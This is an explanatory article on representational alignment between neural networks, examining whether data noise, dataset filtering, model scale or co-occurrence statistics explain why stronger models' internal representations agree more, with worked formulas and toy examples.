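# Data noise, dataset filtering and model scale as explanations for why stronger models agree more with each other

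## What it means for models to agree, and the trend to be explained

A neural network turns each input, such as a word or a photograph, into a long list of numbers. Representational alignment is the degree to which inputs that get similar lists in one network also get similar lists in another. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have found that separately built networks are often aligned to some degree, and several studies have found more alignment among strong models than among weak ones.

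One proposed explanation is statistical. Training data contain errors and every dataset is finite, so each model's lists of numbers are partly off. If stronger models have larger networks and larger or cleaner training sets, their errors should be smaller and the models should agree more. How much of the trend this explains depends on which errors change, because models can come to agree either by losing errors that were their own or by picking up the same errors.

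### Representations and how to compare them

A neural network consists of layers of simple units, each of which produces a number when the network processes an input. In current models, a layer can have thousands of units. Researchers usually take the numbers from all the units in one layer and call this list, or vector, the network's representation of the input. Similar inputs tend to get similar vectors. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) gives the example of the word "dog", whose vector in a language model is fairly close to those of "pet" and "furry" and further from that of "molasses".

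To compare two models, researchers feed both the same inputs, compute how similar each pair of inputs is within each model, and check how well the two sets of similarities match. Ilia Sucholutsky, an AI researcher at New York University, described this to Quanta Magazine as "measuring the similarity of similarities". Comparing the models unit by unit makes no sense because the seventeenth unit of one network has nothing to do with the seventeenth unit of another, and the networks may have different numbers of units.

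The standard notation comes from Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, the paper behind most of the current debate. A representation is a function *f* that assigns a vector *f*(*x*) to each input *x*. The similarity of two inputs is the inner product of their vectors:

$$K(x_i, x_j) = \langle f(x_i), f(x_j) \rangle$$

To compute it, one multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. For vectors scaled to the same length, the result is larger the more closely they point in the same direction. The table of these values for all pairs of inputs is the model's kernel, and alignment is any measure of how similar two kernels are. (In other parts of AI research "alignment" means that a system acts on human values or intentions. That is a separate subject.)

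The same method works for models that take different kinds of input, as long as the inputs come in pairs. A vision model processes a set of photographs, a language model processes their captions, and researchers compare the two kernels. In an example from Huh and colleagues, if the models are aligned, the similarity between the words "apple" and "orange" in the language model roughly matches the similarity between pictures of the two fruits in the vision model.

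Two measures of alignment recur in this literature. Neighbour overlap, also known as the mutual k-nearest-neighbour score, is the share of an input's *k* nearest neighbours that two models have in common, averaged over all *n* inputs:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_k^A(i) \cap N_k^B(i)|}{k}$$

Here *N* is the set of the *k* inputs closest to input *i*, in model A or in model B. For example, suppose two toy models represent five words with one number per word, and let *k* = 2.

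| Word | Model A | Two nearest in A | Model B | Two nearest in B | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1 | wolf, cat | 30 | cat, wolf | 2 |
| wolf | 2 | dog, cat | 36 | trout, cat | 1 |
| cat | 4 | wolf, dog | 31 | dog, wolf | 2 |
| trout | 8 | jellyfish, cat | 39 | wolf, jellyfish | 1 |
| jellyfish | 10 | trout, cat | 44 | trout, wolf | 1 |

The models share 7 of 10 neighbours, so the overlap is 0.7. The numbers in model B are all much larger, but this doesn't affect the overlap. The main disagreement is over the wolf, which model A puts with the dog and model B puts next to the trout.

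With so few words, much of the 0.7 score could be due to chance. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that two unrelated representations have an expected overlap of *k*/(*n* − 1), where *k* is the number of neighbours and *n* the number of inputs. Here that is 2/4, or 0.5. With ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs, as in the best-known experiment, the expected overlap is just under 0.01.

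The other measure, centred kernel alignment or CKA, takes in all pairs of inputs at once. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it for comparing neural networks. In its simplest, linear form it is

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^{\top}Y \rVert_F}$$

*X* and *Y* hold the two models' representations, with one row per input, one column per unit, and each column's average subtracted. The symbol ‖·‖<sub>F</sub> is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The numerator equals the similarity of each pair of inputs in one model times that pair's similarity in the other, summed over all pairs. It is large when the same pairs are similar in both models. The denominator scales the result to lie between 0 and 1.

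Rotating all of a model's vectors together, or multiplying them all by one constant, leaves CKA unchanged, but stretching some directions more than others changes it. Kornblith and colleagues chose this property deliberately. They prove that a measure unaffected by any such stretch gives the same score to all layers with at least as many units as there are test inputs, which makes it useless for comparing those layers.

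For the toy models, with one number per word, CKA reduces to the squared correlation between the two columns of numbers, which is 0.76. Moving the jellyfish in model B from 44 to 144 lowers CKA to 0.57, because CKA depends on how far away the distant items are. Neighbour overlap stays at 0.7, since it depends only on which items are close and the jellyfish was already at the edge.

### The 2024 study

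Kornblith and colleagues reported that wider networks (those with more units per layer) learn more similar representations. Huh and colleagues later proposed the platonic representation hypothesis, a much broader claim that networks with different training data, training objectives and even types of input are converging on one shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know the outside world only by the shadows it casts. The shadows correspond to the training data.

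Their first experiment compared 78 vision models. Seventeen were vision transformers, a design borrowed from language models, in sizes from "tiny" to "giant". Sixty were older convolutional networks trained on various collections of natural and synthetic images, and one was a network with random weights. Huh and colleagues rated the models by testing how well a simple classifier could use each one's representations on 19 image classification tasks. They counted a task as solved if a model reached at least 80% of the best score among the 78. They grouped the models by this transfer performance and measured the average neighbour overlap within each group, with *k* = 10, on 1,000 photographs of places.

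Groups that solved more tasks had higher overlap. Strong models formed a tight cluster, while weak ones were scattered. Random errors specific to each model would produce this pattern, but so would other causes. The models differed in size, design, objective and training images, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of cleaner or larger data from the effects of the other differences.

The second experiment attracted the most attention because it compared models with no type of input in common. It used 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia and, by Quanta Magazine's count, five vision models and 11 language models. The researchers ran each image through the vision models and each caption through the language models, averaging each language model's vectors over the words of the caption. Nobody knows in advance which layers should correspond, so the researchers computed the overlap for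 every pairing of a vision layer with a language layer and kept the highest score. They rated each language model by how well it predicted a large sample of web text.

Alignment rose roughly linearly with this language score, and also rose with the ability of the vision model. CLIP, a vision model trained on images and their captions, aligned with language models more closely than other vision models did, but lost some of that alignment after further training on image classification. Language models that aligned better with a strong vision model also did better on tests of common sense and school mathematics.

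The highest score was about 0.16 out of a possible 1, which means that an image and its caption shared on average 1.6 of their ten nearest neighbours. By chance they would share about 0.1, so the models clearly have something in common, but more than eight of the ten neighbours still differ on average. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 indicates "strong alignment with the remaining gap being 'noise'" or "poor alignment with major differences left to explain".

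A perfect score of 1 is probably the wrong standard for judging agreement between models. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) measured newer models on Wikipedia images and captions. The best score between a vision model and a language model was 0.143, while two vision models processing the same images reached 0.538. So even models with the same type of input share only about half of their neighbours. The large difference between the two scores has something to do with the step from images to text.

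The trend also depends on how agreement is measured. When Huh and colleagues first tried CKA, they found only a very weak trend, even among models of the same type. They argue that CKA is too strict, since it may not matter whether two models agree on exactly how similar an orange is to Bill Gates. When they varied the number of neighbours compared, the trend was clear for small neighbourhoods and much less clear for large ones. The increase in agreement is therefore mainly about which items are close to each other.

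Later studies differ on how far the trend holds. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) finds that it weakens on larger test sets and levels off for newer language models. Herbst and colleagues find that it persists for newer models if the captions are clean and informative.

### Proposed causes, and where noise comes in

Huh and colleagues propose three causes for convergence. One, which they call the multitask scaling hypothesis, is that broad training leaves models less room to differ. Every training example and every task rules out some representations, so fewer representations are good enough for a thousand tasks than for ten. Predicting the next word of a text counts as broad training because it involves many different tasks.

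The capacity hypothesis starts from the assumption that one representation is best for the usual training objectives. Small networks may be unable to express it and will then learn approximations, which may differ between networks. Larger networks are more likely to be able to express it, and with enough data they learn representations close to it and therefore close to each other.

Size alone would not make models agree, since a very large network could fit the same data in many different ways. Training tends to favour simple solutions, partly because engineers add penalties for complexity, but it does so even without them. If this tendency is stronger in larger networks, as the paper supposes in its simplicity bias hypothesis, training will lead them to a smaller set of solutions.

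The paper also proposes what the common end point might be. Imagine a world of separate events, in which every picture or sentence identifies its event without any loss of information. Take a model that learns to tell whether two observations occurred close together in time. Huh and colleagues show that under mild conditions the best such model has the kernel

$$\langle f(x_a), f(x_b) \rangle = \log \frac{P(x_a, x_b)}{P(x_a)\,P(x_b)} + c$$

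where *P*(*x<sub>a</sub>*, *x<sub>b</sub>*) is the probability that the two observations occur together and *c* is a constant. The logarithm is known as pointwise mutual information. It is positive for things that occur together more often than chance would predict. Since the events are the same whether a camera or a writer records them, vision and language models would arrive at the same kernel. The authors present this as one candidate only, and real captions do lose information.

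Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) give the noise explanation in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*. They divide a representation into a signal that depends only on the input, a bias that comes from the model's design and training, and an estimation error that comes from learning on limited data. They argue that stronger models typically have larger or more carefully filtered training sets, so their estimation error is smaller and their similarities are closer to the signal.

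This claim is about how far each model falls from a target and leaves open why there is a target. If the models' errors are independent of one another, shrinking them will bring the models together whether the target is pointwise mutual information or some convention of how people write on the web. Bangachev and colleagues therefore treat "Representations align, but toward what?" as a separate question. Their answer, a common structure of objects and their attributes, belongs to the signal part of their theory, not the noise part.

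The explanations are compatible, but they predict different things. If noise is the main cause, cleaning a dataset should raise alignment even when the cleaning adds no new tasks. On the multitask account, training on a greater variety of tasks should raise alignment even if the data had no errors to begin with. On the capacity account, a small network would still be less aligned than a large one after training on unlimited clean data.

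Quanta Magazine points out that when several models learn from the same dataset, the stronger ones may also agree more because they are better at capturing its quirks. If thousands of web pages repeat the same false caption, models that learn from those pages will tend to agree on the falsehood. Shared errors like this raise alignment, while independent errors lower it. Agreement between models with different training data is therefore better evidence of a common signal, and agreement between vision and language models is better still. This is why the Wikipedia experiment is such important evidence despite its low scores.

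"Noise" has three meanings in this debate. Data noise is wrong, garbled or uninformative content in the training data, such as a photograph of a cat labelled "truck". Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, add such errors independently to each network's training data. In their simplest setting, the target is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a random term, *y* = *w* · *x* + *ε*. The signal-to-noise ratio is then the variance of the weights divided by the variance of the random term.

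Estimation error is the part of a trained model's representation that is inaccurate because the training data were finite and noisy. Rare words are the clearest example. If "quokka" occurs in only ten sentences of a training set, the model has little information about where to place it, even if all ten sentences are accurate. Removing all the noise from the data would therefore reduce estimation error but not eliminate it.

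Test noise is imprecision in the inputs that researchers use to measure alignment. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (Kutlu, 2026) gives the example of image captions. One person describing a street scene might mention the bus and leave out the cyclist, while another does the reverse. Even if a vision model and a language model represented the scene identically, a comparison based on a single caption would not show perfect alignment. Cleaner training data cannot fix this, but better captions can help, and Huh and colleagues found higher scores with more detailed ones. Herbst and colleagues describe the Wikipedia captions as short and noisy, so part of the gap between 0.16 and 1 may come from the captions rather than the models.

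## The argument that better data brings models closer to a shared signal

Explaining the differences between models as noise requires an account of what else their representations contain. Bangachev and colleagues start from the linear representation hypothesis, an older idea that a model stores each attribute of an object as a direction in its vector space. An object's vector is then roughly the sum of the directions for its attributes. The classic evidence is that, with word vectors, subtracting "woman" from "man" gives about the same vector as subtracting "queen" from "king", which suggests that the same direction represents gender in both pairs.

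### A representation as a sum of attributes

Their model writes a representation as

$$f_\theta(X) = A\,\big(Z(X) \odot M(X)\big) + \eta_X$$

Here *X* is the object, *f* the design of the network and *θ* its trained parameters. *Z*(*X*) is a list of *m* entries, one for each possible attribute, with a 1 if the object has the attribute and a 0 if it doesn't. *M*(*X*) lists the weight of each attribute. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry, which sets the weight of any attribute the object lacks to zero. *A* is the dictionary, a table whose *m* columns are the directions of the attributes. Multiplying by *A* adds up these directions in proportion to their weights. The last term, *η*, is the estimation error.

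*Z*, the shared signal in the theory, depends only on the object, so it is the same for every model. The weights, the directions and the error vary from model to model.

Suppose every animal has four attributes with a weight of 0.5 each, the directions are all perpendicular and there is no error. A dog is an animal, furry, four-legged and tame. A wolf is an animal, furry, four-legged and wild, and a trout is an animal, scaly, finned and wild. The dog and the wolf share three attributes, so the inner product of their vectors is 3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The inner product is 0.5 for the wolf and the trout, and 0.25 for the dog and the trout. Two models could use different directions and still produce the same three inner products.

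In real models the weights are unequal, the directions are not quite perpendicular and there is some error. The paper sets limits on each of these:

| Symbol | Meaning | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| *Z* | which attributes the object has | *k* ones, where *k* is much smaller than *m* |
| *M* | weight of each attribute | between *φ*/√*k* and *Φ*/√*k* if the object has the attribute |
| *A* | direction of each attribute | length 1, and the inner product of two different directions is at most *ε*<sub>dict</sub> in size |
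| *η* | estimation error | length at most *ε*<sub>noise</sub>, with high probability |

Here *k* is the number of attributes per object, no longer the number of neighbours. All representations have length 1, which fits the division by √*k* because *k* perpendicular directions with weights of 1/√*k* add up to a vector of length 1. The paper also assumes that *ε*<sub>dict</sub> is much smaller than 1/*k*. If there are more attributes than dimensions, *ε*<sub>dict</sub> can't be zero, because a space with 2,000 dimensions can hold only 2,000 perpendicular directions.

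### Signal, bias and noise in a similarity

Write *v*<sub>1</sub> and *v*<sub>2</sub> for the attribute parts of two objects' representations. Multiplying out the inner product gives

$$\langle f(X_1), f(X_2)\rangle = \langle v_1, v_2\rangle + \langle f(X_1),\eta_2\rangle + \langle f(X_2),\eta_1\rangle - \langle \eta_1,\eta_2\rangle$$

The minus sign is there because each of the two middle terms already includes the product of the errors, which should count only once.

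The first term is the sum of a signal and a small bias. The signal comes from the attributes that both objects have, each of which contributes the product of its weights in the two objects. If the objects share *s* attributes, the signal lies between *φ*²*s*/*k* and *Φ*²*s*/*k*. The bias comes from pairs of different attributes, because their directions are not exactly perpendicular. There are at most *k*² such pairs, and each adds at most *ε*<sub>dict</sub>*Φ*²/*k*, so the bias is at most *kε*<sub>dict</sub>*Φ*².

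The three remaining terms come from the noise. The inner product of an error with a vector of length 1 can't be larger than the error's length, so the first two terms are at most *ε*<sub>noise</sub> each. The product of the two errors is smaller still, so the total is at most 3*ε*<sub>noise</sub>.

Let *u* = *kε*<sub>dict</sub>*Φ*² + 3*ε*<sub>noise</sub> be the most that bias and noise can add or take away together. Proposition 1 of the paper requires *u* to be at most 1. For any margin *γ* above zero, it has two parts:

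$$s \ge \frac{2k}{\phi^2}\Big(u + \frac{\gamma}{2}\Big) \;\Rightarrow\; \langle f(X_1), f(X_2)\rangle \ge u + \gamma$$

$$\langle f(X_1), f(X_2)\rangle \ge u + \gamma \;\Rightarrow\; s \ge \frac{k}{\Phi^2}\,\gamma$$

This means that two objects with enough attributes in common must have a high similarity, and two objects with a high similarity must have some attributes in common. The proof uses only the limits above. For the first part, bias and noise lower the similarity by at most *u*, and the first condition requires enough signal to make up for that. For the second part, they raise the similarity by at most *u*, so the rest must come from shared attributes.

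For example, if objects have 32 attributes each, *φ* = *Φ* = 1, *ε*<sub>dict</sub> = 0.001 and *γ* = 0.1, the bias is at most 0.032. If the error has a length of at most 0.05, *u* is 0.032 + 0.15 = 0.182. The first condition becomes *s* ≥ 64 × 0.232 = 14.8, so 15 shared attributes guarantee a high similarity. Halving the error lowers the number of shared attributes needed to 11.

| Error at most | *u* | "High" similarity starts at | Shared attributes that guarantee it | Fewest that allow it | Undecided |
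|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.182 | 0.282 | 15 | 4 | 4 to 14 |
| 0.025 | 0.107 | 0.207 | 11 | 4 | 4 to 10 |
| 0 | 0.032 | 0.132 | 6 | 4 | 4 to 5 |

The proposition is about a single model, but its conditions depend on *Z*, which all models share. If two models satisfy the assumptions, both must give a high similarity to pairs of objects that share 15 attributes and a low similarity to pairs that share three. They can disagree only about pairs in the undecided range. Halving the error shrinks that range from eleven counts of shared attributes to seven.

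Part of the drop from 15 to 11 comes from a lower threshold for "high" similarity, which is 0.282 in the first row and 0.207 in the second. If the threshold stays at 0.282, halving the error lowers the number of shared attributes that guarantees high similarity only to 13. The smallest number that allows high similarity then rises from four to six, so the undecided range still shrinks to seven counts.

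The result may also explain why Huh and colleagues saw a clear trend in neighbour overlap and hardly any in CKA. Close neighbours share many attributes, so the signal dominates their similarity. CKA also counts distant pairs, which share almost nothing. Their similarity consists mostly of bias and noise, which differ from model to model.

Neighbour overlap is still a stricter test than the one in the proposition, because it depends on the order of the closest objects. Two candidates that are both certain to count as similar may still swap places. In the example, one candidate is certain to rank above another only if it shares at least 12 more attributes with the object being compared, or at least seven more if the error is halved. Less error therefore also helps with neighbour overlap, but the guarantee is weak for neighbours that are about equally close.

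### From smaller errors to stronger models

Bangachev and colleagues briefly use this to explain the trend. Stronger models typically learn from "larger or more carefully filtered datasets", so their error term is smaller. They think the same reasoning explains an earlier finding that larger language models represent the truth of a statement more linearly, since a model with less error comes closer to an exact sum of attributes.

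The argument is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it directly, because none of its experiments compares models trained on filtered and unfiltered versions of the same data. Its indirect evidence on noise comes from a test with common and rare words and a regression over pairs of released models. The models in its experiments have at most 4 billion parameters.

Larger datasets don't always increase agreement between models. In Umar and Laio's controlled experiments, alignment rose steadily with the signal-to-noise ratio, but as the training set grew, it first fell and then rose.

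The numbers in the example are also much more favorable than those in real models. To find attributes, Bangachev and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn a dictionary of directions and rebuild each representation from a few of them. The residual is the part that the autoencoder fails to rebuild. With 32 directions per object, the reported residuals range from about 0.16 to 0.50. If these were the lengths of the errors, the guarantee in the example would never apply, because for errors above 0.14 it requires more than 32 attributes, and each object has only 32.

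The weights cause a similar problem. The example sets *φ* and *Φ* both to 1, which makes all weights equal. In the autoencoders, the 95th-percentile weight was between 4.5 and 23 times as large as the 5th-percentile weight. Even a ratio of 4.5 would raise the number of shared attributes required in the example to more than 40, whatever the error. Proposition 1 therefore helps describe how noise could matter, but it does not give a usable prediction of how much two actual models agree.

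The residual is not a good measure of random error either. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) examined autoencoders for several language models and could predict about half of the residual vector from the original representation with a simple linear formula. Larger autoencoders mostly had high error on the same passages as smaller ones. Random error would not be this predictable, so much of the residual must be structure that the autoencoder did not capture.

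This may also explain a pattern in the residuals of Bangachev and colleagues. They tested a smaller and a larger model from each family, and on captioned photographs with 32 directions, the larger model had the larger residual in 12 of 15 comparisons. The more likely reason is that larger models represent more detail than 32 directions can hold. If the residuals were noise instead, they would contradict the claim that stronger models have less noise. In either case, the residuals don't show that estimation error falls as models get stronger.

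The limit of 3*ε*<sub>noise</sub> is a worst case, in which each error points along the other object's representation. An error of length 0.05 in a random direction in 2,048 dimensions would typically have an inner product of only about 0.001 with a given vector of length 1, whereas one shared attribute in the example adds 1/32, or about 0.03. Such errors would hardly ever change which neighbours are closest. Even errors ten times as long would typically shift a similarity by only half as much as one shared attribute does. For noise to explain much disagreement, the errors must be large or must point along the directions that carry attributes. This would happen, for example, if a model gave a rare animal the wrong attributes, which seems likely enough. But the model of Bangachev and colleagues limits only the length of the error, not its direction.

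Proposition 1 also does not distinguish independent errors, which lower agreement between models, from shared errors, which raise it. In their own word test, Bangachev and colleagues left out pairs from the same family when comparing models of the same type, because training on similar data makes the noise "highly correlated".

Filtering can change the weights in *M* as well as the error term because, by the paper's definition, those weights depend on the training dataset. If several companies keep encyclopedia articles and drop forum posts, the same attributes may become important in all their models. The models would then agree more even if none had become more accurate.

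### Evidence for the signal and the bias

Bangachev and colleagues tested the other two parts of their model more directly. They used 24 models, six each of language models, text-embedding models (which turn whole texts into single vectors), image models and models trained on images with captions. The last group represents both images and text, so each captioned image had 30 representations.

For each representation, they trained an autoencoder with a dictionary of 16,384 directions. It could use 32 directions per input for text models, 64 for models trained on captioned images and 128 for image models, assuming that a picture contains more information than a one-sentence caption. They dropped directions that were active for more than 10% of inputs, which probably don't stand for one specific attribute, and those active for fewer than 0.001%. Then they measured neighbour overlap with ten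 neighbours on random samples of 1,000 inputs, for both the original ("dense") representations and the lists of active attributes.

The sparse lists usually agreed more than the dense representations, especially between image and text models. The exceptions were mostly pairs of models with the same type of input, many of which already agreed closely. The gain in agreement was large for two image models trained to fill in hidden parts of pictures, which Huh and colleagues had found aligned unusually poorly with other models.

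This fits the idea that models share a set of attributes despite their differences, but part of the gain may come from subtracting the average representation, which raises alignment by itself. The autoencoders subtract a learned offset, which starts out as that average, before they extract attributes, while the dense representations are raw. The sparse lists also agreed less than the dense representations when the comparison used 100 neighbours instead of ten. Bangachev and colleagues attribute this to the agreement being local, since 100 neighbours are a tenth of the whole sample.

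A second test paired the attributes of two models one to one in the best possible way and measured the correlation between the pairs. It was thousands of standard deviations higher than when the same calculation was run with the objects shuffled. This shows that the attributes are related, but with so much data even a modest correlation would be that far from chance.

A match between whole representations doesn't guarantee a match between their attributes. Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, also assume that models recover one sparse set of concepts. They distinguish between translating one model's representations into another's and having the same concepts active in both. In theory, each implies the other if every representation has only one description in terms of concepts. Autoencoder dictionaries don't guarantee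 this because they have more directions than dimensions. In their experiments, training for good translation did not reliably produce matching concepts, or the reverse. The shared *Z* is therefore more of an assumption than a finding.

To test for bias, Bangachev and colleagues subtracted each model's average representation over the dataset from every representation and scaled the results back to length 1. Neighbour overlap rose for all pairs of models. The results were similar on two other sets of captioned images and, for nearly all pairs, on other measures. One reason may be that an input whose vector is close to the average has a fairly high similarity to all the others, so it turns up as a neighbour of many of them. Which inputs do this can depend on the model, and subtracting the average removes much of the effect.

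Bangachev and colleagues acknowledge that the average only roughly approximates a model's bias. But centring raises agreement without changing a model's training data or what it learned from them, so some of the disagreement between released models is not due to random noise.

### The rival account: co-occurrence

Huh and colleagues proposed a different target for convergence, pointwise mutual information. Suppose that "ski" appears in 200 of 10,000 passages and "December" in 500. By chance, they would appear together in 10. If they appear together in 80, their pointwise mutual information is the natural log of 80/10, or about 2.1. If "August" is as common as "December" but appears with "ski" in only five passages, the value is the natural log of 5/10, or about −0.7. On this account, the similarity between a model's representations of two items approaches their pointwise mutual information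 plus a constant.

The argument concerns models trained by contrastive learning, in which they learn to tell observations that occurred together from random combinations. The ideal score for a pair is the logarithm of the odds that its two observations occurred together, which equals their pointwise mutual information plus a constant.

Huh and colleagues tested this on colours. They derived one arrangement of colours from how often they occur together in small photographs, and others from two language models. All roughly matched a standard map of how people perceive colour. Since real photographs and texts produced similar arrangements, the idea doesn't depend entirely on the proof's idealised assumption that pictures and sentences lose no information. However, colour is only one small and unusually orderly domain.

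Bangachev and colleagues raise four objections:

- Co-occurrence statistics may differ between datasets and between images and text, so there may be no single target.
- A table of pointwise mutual information for billions of items may not fit into representations with at most a few thousand dimensions.
- Contrastive models such as CLIP also learn a scaling factor, the temperature, during training, and this changes which representations are best.
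- The theory covers certain contrastive models, and it is unclear how it applies to language models and many image models.

The second objection is that vectors may be unable to reproduce the table of pointwise mutual information. Vectors with *d* entries can only produce a table of similarities with a rank of at most *d*, which means that all its rows are combinations of *d* basic patterns. The table of pointwise mutual information would have to be close to such a table, and Bangachev and colleagues know of no evidence that it is. It would also have to be a possible table of inner products. "Salt" and "pepper" may each occur near the other more often than near another copy of the same word, but two vectors can't both have a larger inner product with each other than with themselves. Adding a constant to the whole table doesn't help.

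Some evidence on rank comes from *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025), which built tables of the log-probabilities that language models assign to many continuations of many texts. Low-rank tables approximated these tables well, and relations between the rows in one language model also held in others. Subtracting the log of each continuation's overall probability would turn such a table into pointwise mutual information between texts and continuations, and would change its rank by at most one. This weakens the objection for language models but doesn't settle it for images or for pairs of objects.

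*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) offers the most detailed support for the co-occurrence account. Simple word-embedding models learn the strongest patterns in a table that approximates the pointwise mutual information between words. In Wikipedia, how often two months occur together depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. From this, Karkada and colleagues derive that the vectors for the months should lie on a loop and those for historical years on an open curve. They found these shapes in word embeddings and inside large language models.

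The last finding partly answers the fourth objection, since large language models are not contrastive. But the proofs cover only word embeddings, and large language models also use context. For example, "May" can be a month or a verb, and the months form a better circle when the prompt makes clear which is meant.

The third objection from Bangachev and colleagues relies on an earlier proof about the training objective of Google's SigLIP models, which learn from images and captions. *Global Minimizers of Sigmoid Contrastive Loss* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2025) shows that if the temperature and an offset are trainable, training can push the loss to zero for any arrangement in which every matching pair is more similar than every mismatched pair. One model might give matching pairs a similarity of 0.3 and mismatched ones 0.1, and another might use 0.9 and −0.2. Both would be optimal,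 so the objective doesn't force their similarities to agree. But the proof assumes that each image matches only its own caption. In the account of Huh and colleagues, some pairs occur together more often than others, and the loss can't reach zero if the same pair can appear both as a genuine match and as a random combination. The objection is therefore strongest for datasets in which almost every pair is unique.

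Filtering should have different effects under the two accounts. If the target is a fixed list of attributes, filtering can bring models closer to it but can't change it. If the target is co-occurrence, a filter that removes many sports pages also changes how often "ski" occurs with "December", which changes the target for every model trained on the filtered data.

The work on months also suggests that broad structure can survive a lot of damage to the data. Karkada and colleagues deleted all co-occurrences between months from Wikipedia's word statistics, and the months still formed a circle in the right order. Words such as "ski" and "beach" also carry information about the season, and together they were enough to place the months correctly. Random errors in the data should therefore do little harm to structure that many words support, but they should matter more for details that depend on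 a few rare words.

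## Theory: how independent and shared errors determine agreement

A formula for two models shows how much it matters whether their errors are independent or shared.

### Two ways to reach the same score

Suppose two models each give a similarity score to many pairs of inputs. Every score is the sum of a signal *s*, an error *b* that both models make, and an error *e* that differs between them:

$$x_1 = s + b + e_1, \qquad x_2 = s + b + e_2$$

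Let *S*, *B* and *E* be the variances of these parts over all pairs of inputs, and assume that the parts are uncorrelated. The two models' scores then have a covariance of *S* + *B*, since *e*<sub>1</sub> and *e*<sub>2</sub> have nothing in common. Each model's scores have a variance of *S* + *B* + *E*. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives their correlation:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{S+B}{S+B+E}$$

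The covariance between one model's scores and the signal is only *S*. The correlation with the signal is therefore

$$\frac{S}{\sqrt{S\,(S+B+E)}} = \sqrt{\frac{S}{S+B+E}}$$

Shared error raises agreement exactly as signal does, so two very different pairs of models can have the same score:

| Pair of models | *S* | *B* | *E* | Agreement | Correlation with signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate pair | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
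| Misled pair | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Misled pair with half the independent error | 1 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.47 |
| Misled pair with half the shared error | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.53 |

Halving the misled pair's independent error makes the models agree much more but hardly improves them, whereas halving their shared error improves them more but makes them agree less. A filter that removes a falsehood found in every company's training data could therefore lower the agreement between the companies' models.

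The formula is a special case of one that Saccenti, Hendriks and Smilde (2020) derived for laboratory measurements in *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error*. In a laboratory, a mistake in preparing a blood sample can affect every substance measured in it. Their formula also allows the two signals to differ. If the signals have a correlation of *ρ*<sub>0</sub> and the same variance, the numerator becomes *ρ*<sub>0</sub>*S* + *B*. Even if the signals were unrelated, the misled pair would have an agreement of 3/5, or 0.6. Testing the models on more inputs would only bring the measured agreement closer to 0.6.

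Comparing a model with one that makes different errors is more useful. If a vision model and a language model have errors as large as the misled pair's but share none of them, their agreement is *S*/(*S* + *B* + *E*), or 0.2. For two models as good as the accurate pair, agreement would still be 0.8.

### Spearman's correction for noise

Without shared error, the formula reduces to a result that the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904. Independent errors in two measurements pull their correlation towards zero, which is called attenuation. The agreement between two models equals the product of their correlations with the signal, even if their errors differ in size. For example, two strong models whose correlations with the signal are 0.95 would have an agreement of 0.90, two weak models with correlations of 0.6 would have 0.36, and a strong and a weak model would have 0.57. This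 matches the pattern Huh and colleagues saw among vision models.

Spearman also showed how to estimate what the correlation would be without the noise. The correction uses reliability, the share of a measurement's variance that is not random error, an idea that PMC Lab credits to the same 1904 paper. The corrected correlation is

$$r'_{xy} = \frac{r_{xy}}{\sqrt{r_{xx}\, r_{yy}}}$$

where *r<sub>xy</sub>* is the observed correlation and *r<sub>xx</sub>* and *r<sub>yy</sub>* are the two reliabilities. The usual way to estimate reliability is to measure the same thing twice. In a study of yeast genes, *Accounting for Experimental Noise Reveals That mRNA Levels, Amplified by Post-Transcriptional Processes*, the reliability is the correlation between repeated measurements.

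For AI models, researchers could train each design twice on separate data. If agreement were 0.2 between vision and language models and 0.8 between two models of the same type, the corrected value would be 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The misled pair would produce these numbers, and 0.25 is *S*/(*S* + *B*), the share of signal in what models of the same type have in common. The accurate pair would have a corrected value of 1. Researchers could therefore use the correction to distinguish the two situations, but only if vision and language models don't share errors.

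The correction is also unstable when reliabilities are low, as they may be with short image captions. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize* reports a simulation of psychological tests with a true correlation of 0.80. The corrected values ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, although no correlation can be above 1.

### Two linear networks with the same teacher

Spearman's formula doesn't give the size of the independent error. Umar and Laio calculate it for a very simple network. A "teacher" with *d* fixed weights *w* turns each input *x*, a list of *d* random numbers, into a target *y* = *w* · *x* + *ε*, where *ε* is noise. Two "student" networks each estimate the weights from their own *n* examples, with separate inputs and noise, so they have only the teacher in common.

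Each student is a two-layer linear network. Its first layer turns the input into *k* hidden numbers, which are the representation, and its second layer combines them into one output. Training starts from small random weights and continues until the training error is as low as possible. Linear networks that start this way tend to learn a first layer whose hidden numbers are all multiples of the same weighted sum of the inputs. Two students' representations can therefore be compared by comparing the *d* weights in each student's sum.

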